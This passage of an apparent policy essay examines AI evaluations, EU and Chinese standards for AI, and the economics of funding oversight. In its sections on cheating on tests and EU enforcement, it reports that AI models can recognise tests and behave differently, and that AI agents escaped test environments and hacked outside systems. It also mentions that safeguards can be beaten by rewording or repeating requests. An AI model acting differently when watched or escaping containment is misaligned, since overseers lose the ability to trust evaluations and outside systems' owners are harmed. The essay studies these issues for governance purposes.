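A different test of two of the same models looks less abrupt. FrontierCyber, which the security company Irregular runs, sets models security objectives on real software and hardware and sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

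| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still scored well below the maximum, and neither model solved any Elite challenges. A test can therefore stay useful for more than one model generation, at least if its designers include problems far beyond current models. Predicting which problems those are is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty levels do not match how hard the challenges are for models.

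METR has had similar trouble with its time horizons. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and it has to keep building longer ones. A 27-hour task takes a skilled professional about two thirds of a working week, so METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take people.

Measurements become much less precise when a model can complete nearly all the tasks in a test suite. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to that point, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to thirteen months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The measurement could therefore barely distinguish the model from one a year more advanced.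 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also reports that her January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year already seemed much too conservative after seven weeks.

More long tasks would narrow the interval but not settle what it means. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warned that different conventions for recording human times could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hires. Unlike most jobs, many of its tasks also require no prior knowledge of a company's code.

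Marking is the other bottleneck, because a program can check whether code runs, but much real work has no such test. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic scoring. AI judges are not yet a general solution. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would therefore now learn most from long tasks that people have to mark, which are the most expensive to build.

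A saturated test still has uses. The flame test remained useful after most toys began to pass it, because its purpose is to enforce a fixed limit, not to rank fabrics. Zero Energy could likewise show when a cheaper or freely available model gains the ability that GPT-6.2 Astra already has. Saturation matters most when a regulator wants to know how far beyond the limit a model has gone, or how soon the next one will reach it.

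### Best performance and reliability

Most of these tests measure what a model can do at its best, but many users depend on it being right every time, including when someone repeats or rewords a question.

The two can differ a good deal. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of k correct answers in a row is

P(all correct) = p^k

If a model has a 0.97 probability of answering each question correctly, its probability of answering five in a row correctly is 0.86. This calculation is only an illustration because it assumes that errors are independent, and a model that misreads one picture will probably misread a similar one. Still, it shows that a model can look almost perfect in a single run and be unreliable.

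A regulator may need to know how often a model is right every time, because a legal duty usually protects each person, not the average person. If a government chatbot tells people whether they qualify for a benefit, two applicants in the same circumstances should get the same answer, even if one writes in short sentences and the other rambles. A chatbot that scores 97 per cent when tested once on each question may still give them different answers. Repeated attempts can also get past safeguards. If a model only just meets the Chinese standard of refusing 95 per cent of forbidden questions, and its failures are independent, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

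A regulator assessing whether a model is dangerous should look at its best results, because an attacker who needs four attempts to break into a network has still broken in. To assess whether a hospital can depend on the model, the regulator should look at its worst results.

High reliability is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without failure, and those trials have to resemble real use. METR does not report the length of task that a model completes 99 per cent of the time, because this would require many more tasks, and very short ones. On the simplified time-horizon curve with β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR says that such short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to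 obtain.

### Cheating on a known test

Unlike the products discussed so far, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued on 18 September 2015, Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. During a test, the emission controls worked properly. On the road, the software reduced their effect, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, depending on how people drove them.

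Clark and Hadfield cited this case in 2019 to warn that private investment can generally outpace public spending when companies try to beat a regulation. They mistakenly named the manufacturer as Volvo, but their footnote links to a *New York Times* page about Volkswagen.

The software worked because the official test was predictable. Exact procedures make a test fair, as with Canada's flame test, but they also make it easy for a product that can sense its surroundings to recognise the test. AI models can also pick up signs that they are being tested and behave differently, even if no engineer intended it.

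The fraud came to light in a more encouraging way than Clark and Hadfield's use of the case suggests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads, and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. They published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but emissions improved little. It admitted to the software only after the federal agency and its Californian counterpart made clear that they would not approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. A small team with a different kind of test, backed by officials who could keep cars off the market, had exposed a large company's deception. But this took until the seventh model year, and it was possible only because researchers could obtain ordinary cars and drive them. The nearest equivalent for AI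 would be to examine how a model behaves in real use, and the companies hold most of the records of that use.

### Whether the science is catching up

Researchers would depend less on guessing the right questions if they could read what goes on inside a model. *Interpretability*, the study of how the numbers in a neural network produce its behaviour, aims to make this possible. With a good enough method, an inspector could look for the cause of a dangerous answer before anyone asked the question that triggers it.

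Researchers can already partly inspect what happens inside a model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of patterns in the internal activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable ideas. One became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on other subjects. They also found patterns connected with deception and insecure code, which would be of more interest to an inspector.

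These patterns were only a small part of what the model had learned, and finding the rest by the same method would have taken far more computing power than training the model did. A search that finds nothing suspicious therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. An incomplete method can still be useful as one of several checks, because it may reveal something the others miss.

Methods for examining a model's internal activity are real progress toward a science of how models work, and they weaken any claim that models must remain impossible to understand. But they need access that a chatbot's public interface does not provide. A developer can use them on its latest model, while a regulator cannot unless the developer publishes the weights or opens its systems to inspectors.

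## How laws wait for technical standards

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to look for, prevent and correct biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027, but nobody has yet finished the technical standard that would specify which biases to measure and how. A *technical standard* is a written specification that turns a general requirement into procedures or tests. Standards bodies, which are mostly private, usually draft these specifications.

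### From proposal to postponement

The Act classes hiring software as "high-risk", along with AI for law enforcement, critical infrastructure and other uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. Hadfield and Clark consider the role of private standards bodies a critical feature of the European approach. The Commission asked these bodies to start work in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

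The standards were due in August 2025, which would have given companies a year to adopt them before the high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. But Euronews (2025) reported that April that the work would run into 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only when the standards and other support were ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

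The Parliament and the Council, which together pass EU laws, preferred fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The legislators blamed the postponement on late standards and also on delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act, which have nothing to do with how hard it is to measure AI. They allowed a further delay for systems already on the market. If a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

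Legislators can ban something specific without waiting for a standard. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, the omnibus kept the Act's existing prohibitions. It also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An inspector can test for this by trying to make a system produce such an image. However, a general-purpose image generator breaks the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the law sets no failure rate at which safeguards stop being adequate.

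### How a standards committee works

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the European standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the procedure:

1. The Commission sends a request naming the legal provisions that need standards and the target dates.
2. Working groups of a joint committee, called JTC 21, draft the text. They choose verbs carefully, because "shall" makes a clause a requirement and "should" makes it only a recommendation.
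3. The drafters add an annex that matches each clause to a provision of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
4. National bodies put the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and then hold a formal vote.
5. If the Commission finds that the finished standard reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it must then defend that method in detail. The presumption matters more because, as Hadfield and Clark note, most providers of high-risk systems can certify themselves. Before a self-certified system goes on sale, the standard may be the only outside guide to what compliance requires.

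About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC reports that they included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses, and equality and children's rights groups. The public still sees little of the process because drafting is confidential. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, directs readers to an online shop for the finished standards. Canada's flame test, by contrast, is free to read. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerns the committee's transparency and the range of its experts, both of which bear on the democratic deficit.

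Committees are slow to reach consensus because any participant may object to a detail that affects many others. The group working on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. In a 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that members struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. By November 2025, Commission officials were attributing the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

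The draft cybersecurity standard, for example, fell behind schedule. Work began in November 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The Commission reviewed a draft and found that it did not meet the conditions for citation, so the group had to rewrite it comprehensively. The draft was due for enquiry in August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*, but did not reach that stage until May 2026.

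CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be held for the next version. This saves time, but a mistake spotted during the enquiry could remain in the published standard until the committee revises it.

### What was ready by late 2026

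The table combines the July 2026 list from Portail Qualité with later records for individual standards. "In preparation" means the list showed the standard as unfinished.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, in force October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry, May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
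| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In preparation |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In preparation |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In preparation |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In preparation |

The one finished standard in the table, EN 18286, covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force from 14 October, after citation in the Official Journal.

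The standard was adopted 38 months after the Commission's request, though it needed no new method of testing AI. An international standard on much the same subject had existed since 2023, so a good part of the delay came from procedure rather than gaps in the science. This is the ordinary pacing problem, occurring in a committee instead of the legislature. Missing science better explains the delays to the standards on bias and datasets, which depend on measurement.

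The iTeh Standards entry *prEN 18229-1* forecasts publication of the logging standard on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have only about three months to adopt it before the December deadline. Forecasts have slipped before. In December 2025 the committee expected this draft to reach the enquiry in January, but it got there at the end of May. This time, unless legislators postpone the duties again, they will apply even if the standards are late.

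### A certified process with the result left open

EN 18286 was preceded by an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside certifier can check that it does all this, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover everything the AI Act requires for quality management, which is why Europe needed its own standard.

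A company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still choose its own definition of "fair". Suppose one maker of hiring software defines fairness as judging each applicant correctly, and another defines it as selecting the same share of applicants from each group. Both record their reasons, monitor the results and deal with complaints, so both can earn a certificate. An employer comparing the certificates would not learn that the second product can reject qualified people whom the first accepts.

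"Safe" works the same way, since the company decides how much risk to accept. The certificate still has some value. If the software goes wrong, an investigator can find out who approved it and what the company knew. A company that has to write down its risks may also notice some it would have missed.

The European standard on bias may leave a similar choice to companies. In December 2025, ETUC described the standard's scope as including bias that providers and users do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under that wording, which may have changed since, companies would help define the bias they have to look for. Discrimination law would still bind them.

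Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard should not set pass marks, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool for doctors. They want the general standard to describe families of tests, and separate standards for each sector to set the pass marks. A standard for hospital software, for example, could require the system to detect a minimum share of sick patients. For systems that give different answers to the same question, they propose that laboratories would not need to get identical outputs, but their measurements of a property, such as the error rate, would have to stay within stated limits when they varied the conditions.

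This division of labour is sensible, but it adds a second wait. The omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards for products that contain AI, and these should build on the general standards once the Official Journal has cited the general ones. A medical-device maker that needs a numerical requirement may therefore have to wait for two committees to finish their standards.

### The faster route for general-purpose models

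Legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT, but detailed guidance for these models arrived first. The Commission's AI Office led several months of consultation with companies, academics and civil society, and a code of practice came out in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign.

The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate and red-team the models, reduce serious risks, track incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. In the code, they also promise to publish more about how they test. The code was quicker to draft partly because national standards bodies did not have to agree, and partly because it does not settle the hardest question, which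 is how much risk is acceptable. Instead of setting a fixed limit, like the seven seconds in the flame test, it lets each company set its own criteria.

The code also has less legal force than a cited standard. Hadfield and Clark write that a company following an applicable code is presumed to comply until standards arrive, but the European Union states in the omnibus that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. A company can still use the code to help show that it complies.

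The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also gave the AI Office, with some exceptions, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the office can demand information and inspect the company's premises. These powers could give officials much of the access that outside auditors lack, but officials would still have to decide which tests to run and what result would justify taking a model off the market.

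The first major case may involve models being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

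The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that their tests were closed, and that an accidental escape does not make them real-world tests. The Commission could answer that the agents hacked real systems belonging to people who had not agreed to take part. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. If the companies' argument succeeds, the Commission may be unable to act until a model is released, even if the model has already caused damage outside the laboratory.

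### China's numerical test

China moved from a law to a numerical test much faster. Its interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a government-backed standards committee published the technical requirements about six months later, in February 2024. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of acceptable ones. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. The company must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

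This counts against any broad claim that governments cannot write technical rules for AI. Like the flame test, this test gives companies and officials the same pass mark. The numbers are also reasonably precise. If an official draws 300 questions at random from those a model should refuse, a model that refuses 90 per cent of such questions overall would reach the 95 per cent mark less than once in a hundred attempts. A model that refuses 93 per cent would pass about one time in ten.

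A test is *valid* if a better score goes with less of the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and this kind of precision does not guarantee that. The flame test is fairly valid because fabric that burns slowly on a metal frame also burns slowly on a doll. A refusal rate measures how a model responds to a list of questions that the company itself compiles. The company can train the model on those questions, or block them with the keyword library, and the model may still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. A chatbot can also pass while giving dangerous medical advice in reply to a question it was right to answer, and the test would not detect an agent that breaks into a computer network while carrying out an innocent instruction.

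The validity of the test also depends on what the government wants from it. The content Chinese models must avoid includes political material, discrimination and other harms. A list of banned topics is a fairly direct way to check for political censorship, because the government decides which topics to ban. But nobody can list all the ways a chatbot might harm a distressed user.

China therefore moved quickly because its officials did not need the agreement of 34 national bodies and because they chose to count refusals, which are easy to count. Doing without the agreement reduced outside scrutiny but did not in itself make the test less valid, whereas counting refusals did. European officials could have made a similar choice, because the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing. By July 2026 these were late too, according to the legislators'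 explanation for the postponement.

Hadfield notes that China has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots. Chinese officials could therefore check how valid their test is by comparing the refusal rates of registered chatbots with later complaints and incidents. If chatbots that score 99 per cent cause as much harm as those that score 95 per cent, the threshold or the test needs changing.

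## Why private investment favours capabilities over oversight

A chatbot company has little commercial reason to pay for a study comparing chatbots' refusal rates with the harm they later cause. The study would cost money, and it might show that the company's product needs a stricter test. Hadfield and Clark think that oversight tools in general have this problem. The people who would benefit most from the tools don't decide whether to build them.

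### Costs that fall on other people

Customers pay for better models, so investors can see how money spent on improving a model might earn a return. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Money spent on better oversight is harder for a developer to recover than money spent on capabilities. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital must restore its records and patients wait for treatment, although neither bought anything from the developer. Economists call this an *external cost*, a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it. A test that prevented the break-in would save the hospital a lot of money, but the developer would receive none of it.

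It is also hard to charge for a test once it exists. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to tell whether a model can break into networks, every government and developer can use it, and an extra user costs the laboratory nothing. Economists would call the published test a *public good*, because the supplier cannot easily exclude people who have not paid and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Street lighting is the usual example, since everyone on the street wants it but would prefer the neighbours to pay. The laboratory could keep its test secret and sell it, but then outsiders could not check whether it was reliable.

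Competition makes developers more reluctant to wait for test results. In 2019, Clark and Hadfield described safety as a *collective action problem*. Companies might all be better off if they all slowed down for safety, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the rest. Anthropic's share prospectus supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying the company will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Companies write prospectuses partly to warn investors of everything that could go wrong, so Anthropic's managers may be less worried than this suggests.

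Delaying a model's release for a test can cost more than the test itself. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $185 million a day. If a test delayed a new model by two weeks and the company lost 5 per cent of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $130 million.

Anyone who wants to build such a test therefore has trouble finding a buyer unless a law requires the test. The developer gains little from it, and the hospital does not know that it will be attacked.

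### A hypothetical testing tool

In an example with invented figures, a tool for detecting dangerous hacking skills costs $50 million to develop. Each AI developer would gain $10 million from it because customers and politicians would trust AI more. The rest of society would avoid $400 million in damage. A developer that paid for the tool alone would lose $40 million, so nobody builds it, even though the rest of society would gain eight times what it costs.

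If there are ten developers, they would gain $100 million between them, so they would all come out ahead if they split the bill at $5 million each. But each would gain more if the other nine paid, because the extra trust benefits the whole industry, so they may all wait for one another. The public has the same problem on a larger scale. If 40 million people share the $400 million, each gains $10, which is too little to motivate anyone to organise a collection.

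A law requiring developers to buy the test ends the waiting. If ten developers must each pay $8 million, an investor who spends $50 million can expect $80 million in revenue. If there are only three developers, the same fee brings in $24 million, so the investor would not fund the test.

| Number of developers | Revenue at $8 million each | Profit or loss on one tool | Fee that would just cover the cost |
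|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $24 million | −$26 million | $16.7 million |
| 7 | $56 million | +$6 million | $7.1 million |
| 10 | $80 million | +$30 million | $5 million |
| 13 | $104 million | +$54 million | $3.8 million |

At this fee, the tool needs at least seven paying developers. Two competing tools would cost $100 million to develop and would need thirteen between them. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark, who want licensed private bodies to compete to invent better oversight. They acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. If a regulator covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the market would have three customers. A market for overseeing hiring software would have more, because many companies make it.

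The tool is still worth building even with only three developers. The government could raise the fee to $17 million or cover the $26 million shortfall from taxes, and society would gain far more than it spent. But a mandate with an $8 million fee would not attract private investors on its own.

The example also treats the $50 million as a single payment, though a tool may need to be rebuilt as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months on its hardest cyber range, and two new models then solved it every time they completed a run. A real investor would want a higher fee for a tool expected to outlast only one generation of models.

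### What each side spends

Clark and Hadfield compared the $16.5 billion Alphabet spent on research and development in 2017 with the National Science Foundation's $6 billion, but the comparison was rough even then. Alphabet's figure covered all its development work, not only AI. The foundation funds research in nearly every science and is only one public agency. Neither figure separates out spending on oversight.

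Private spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. That is more than Alphabet's research budget for all of 2017. According to a chart in R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer. Drug makers spend much of their research budgets on clinical trials because regulators require trials before a drug can be sold, whereas Anthropic largely decides for itself how much to spend on testing.

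Nolan also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions or can be terminated, and that some payments run to 2045. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

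Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Investment figures like this can miss a lot. A similar series, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), excludes companies' internal research, their capital spending and all publicly traded companies, so it leaves out the data centres that Google pays for itself.

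Nobody publishes an equivalent total for oversight, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of philanthropic funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a partial count. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, or about a tenth of what Anthropic spent in one quarter. Many of the entries are guesses, and money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice. The grants also pay for much besides oversight tools, including biosecurity and training courses.

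The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Part of the money for AI safety therefore depends on OpenAI's success and could shrink if AI shares fell, even though the fall would not make the models any safer.

Commercial investors back some safety firms too. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market* (2026), by the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, counts about $369 million raised in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in 2026 up to May. The 2025 total is about 0.2 per cent of Stanford's figure for American AI investment. These totals include only deals that companies disclosed and that the vendor classed as AI safety, and the three largest deals account for more than four fifths of the 2026 money.

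Public spending on oversight is harder to isolate. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from the US government between 2013 and 2024, which is about 7 per cent of private investment in 2025 alone. But this total includes AI that agencies bought for their own use, so it is a poor measure of spending on oversight. In Britain, the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million.

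None of these counts includes the safety work that frontier developers do in-house, which could change the comparison considerably. If a company with Anthropic's research budget put a tenth of it into safety, it would spend nearly $1 billion in six months. The figures support the claim that outside oversight gets very little money compared with AI development, but not that safety as a whole does.

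### Safety's share of research

Hadfield and Clark also cite a 2024 estimate by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University that only 2 per cent of AI research concerned safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found the same share using data to the end of 2023. The number of safety articles had grown by 312 per cent since 2018, but the rest of AI research had grown too. The share is an estimate because ETO used a very broad definition of safety and a machine-learning model to identify the articles. It omits articles published only in Chinese and any research that companies keep private.

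A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. This does not mean that the share has quadrupled since ETO's estimate, because the newer count covers three selective conferences and puts fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. It also misses preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

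Still, a 25-fold rise within one consistent count is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers neglect safety unless a law requires someone to pay for it. Most of the growth came from outside the specialised safety organisations and their funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to these organisations or funders, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers are on interpretability or alignment training, which help a developer improve its own models. Only about a sixth are on red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations or monitoring, which are closer to what a public inspector needs, and most of those are on red-teaming. Paper counts measure attention rather than spending, since a short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment that used a million dollars of computing.

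### Safety work that companies pay for

AI companies do a lot of safety work that no law requires. They run their own red teams and train their models on people's judgements. They also bring in outsiders, and Hadfield and Clark mention the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic hired Gryphon in 2023 to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

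Companies also have a large influence on published research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined generative AI papers from 2020 to March 2025 and found that corporate work on safety and reliability had an outsized impact, measured by citations. Companies' lead was largest in model alignment and in testing and evaluation, and most of the testing research covered models before deployment.

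That pattern makes commercial sense, because customers care about many of the faults that developers find before deployment. If an AI assistant invents facts, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email, customers will pay for a model with fewer of these faults. A Fortune profile of Anthropic used the heading "Safety leads to sales" for its passage on this kind of research.

In general, private money is likely to fund safety tools that protect the buyer, but unlikely to fund those that protect other people. No customer wants to pay for a test of whether a model would help them attack a hospital. If the test finds that it would, the developer must add safeguards or keep the product off the market. Similarly, an employer rarely finds out about the qualified people its hiring software rejected, so it has little reason to pay for a test that would count them.

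Developers sometimes pay for tests that could count against a sale, as Anthropic did for biological weapons risks. Their managers may care about the danger, or fear that a disaster would ruin the company or bring stricter laws. Anthropic has another reason because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. But this duty leaves the directors wide discretion, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it.

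Hadfield and Clark do not deny this spending, but they object that the company chooses what the tools should achieve. For example, a company deciding how cautiously its chatbot should talk to distressed teenagers may weigh complaints from annoyed users against the risk of bad publicity, and the public has no say in the decision.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the original claim. Private funding does produce oversight tools, and the problem is which ones. A developer could therefore double its safety budget without proving Hadfield and Clark wrong. Better evidence against their claim would be private funding for tests that embarrass AI companies.

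The security start-up Gray Swan is an exception to the claim that tests which could stop a sale lack private funding. It runs a public arena where people try to make AI models break their rules, and a successful attack reflects badly on the model's developer. A firm that sells AI testing can use such an arena to attract customers. Businesses choosing an AI agent have a reason to care about the results, because an agent that a stranger can manipulate may leak their files. Private firms can therefore fund unflattering tests when the buyer is the one at risk.

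This exception is limited, though, because Gray Swan can close the arena when the publicity no longer justifies the cost, and developers don't have to withdraw models that do badly there.

### What happened in finance

The growth of RegTech after the 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence that legal duties create demand for compliance technology. Governments required banks to run stress tests, assess their risks and report their derivatives trades. Doing this by hand would have taken many clerks. Banks wanted to automate the work, and private firms supplied most of the technology, as Hadfield and Clark describe. The firms could win business by charging less than the clerks would have cost, without having to persuade banks that reporting was good for society.

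Supervisors' own tools developed more slowly. The Bank of England's chief economist described his bank of monitors in 2014, but by 2021 there had been only some experiments, according to Hadfield and Clark. This fits the incentive argument well, since banks must report their trades to stay in business, while nobody requires supervisors to buy such tools. Supervisors may also have had other reasons to be slow, such as tight budgets.

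However, most of this software automated existing rules. A reporting rule specifies what a bank must disclose about a trade, so a programmer can turn it into code, and the supplier can see fairly quickly whether the regulator accepts the reports. A supplier of tests for "fair" hiring software has no such rule. It would have to choose a measure of fairness, show that the measure identifies unlawful discrimination, and persuade an authority to accept it. The authority might still refuse after the supplier had spent its $50 million.

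Bank stress tests required more invention. A supervisor describes a crisis, such as a sharp rise in unemployment, and the bank estimates how much it would lose. Banks measure losses in money and have decades of records of borrowers who stopped paying, but an AI tester has no comparable records for a model that came out last month.

A legal duty also creates demand for whatever proof of compliance the authority will accept, preferably at a low price. If the authority accepts a written risk management plan, companies will buy help with writing plans. Hadfield and Clark recognise that their proposal asks more of private firms than finance did, since the firms would have to work out the technical requirements themselves. The experience of finance makes it likely that a mandate for AI oversight would attract buyers and suppliers, but it is weak evidence that the suppliers would invent good tests.

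### Liability and insurance

A government could also create demand for safety tests by making developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to buy a test that prevents it. Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, requires companies to take reasonable care not to harm people. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* notes that plaintiffs are already suing AI developers over chatbots and self-harm.

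The testing tool from the earlier example shows how strong this reason would have to be. Suppose three developers would each cause a third of the $400 million in damage, or about $133 million. If courts made each developer pay for 30 per cent of its share, the tool would save each one $40 million in compensation. Together with the original $10 million benefit, that would make the tool worth $50 million to a single developer, which is what it costs. A mandate at $8 million each failed with three developers, but liability could work because each company is responsible for a large share of the damage.

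With ten developers, each would cause $40 million of damage, and none would build the tool alone unless courts made it pay for the full amount. But an outside firm could build the tool and sell it to all ten. Liability removes much of the temptation to let others pay, since a developer can reduce the claims against it only by testing its own models.

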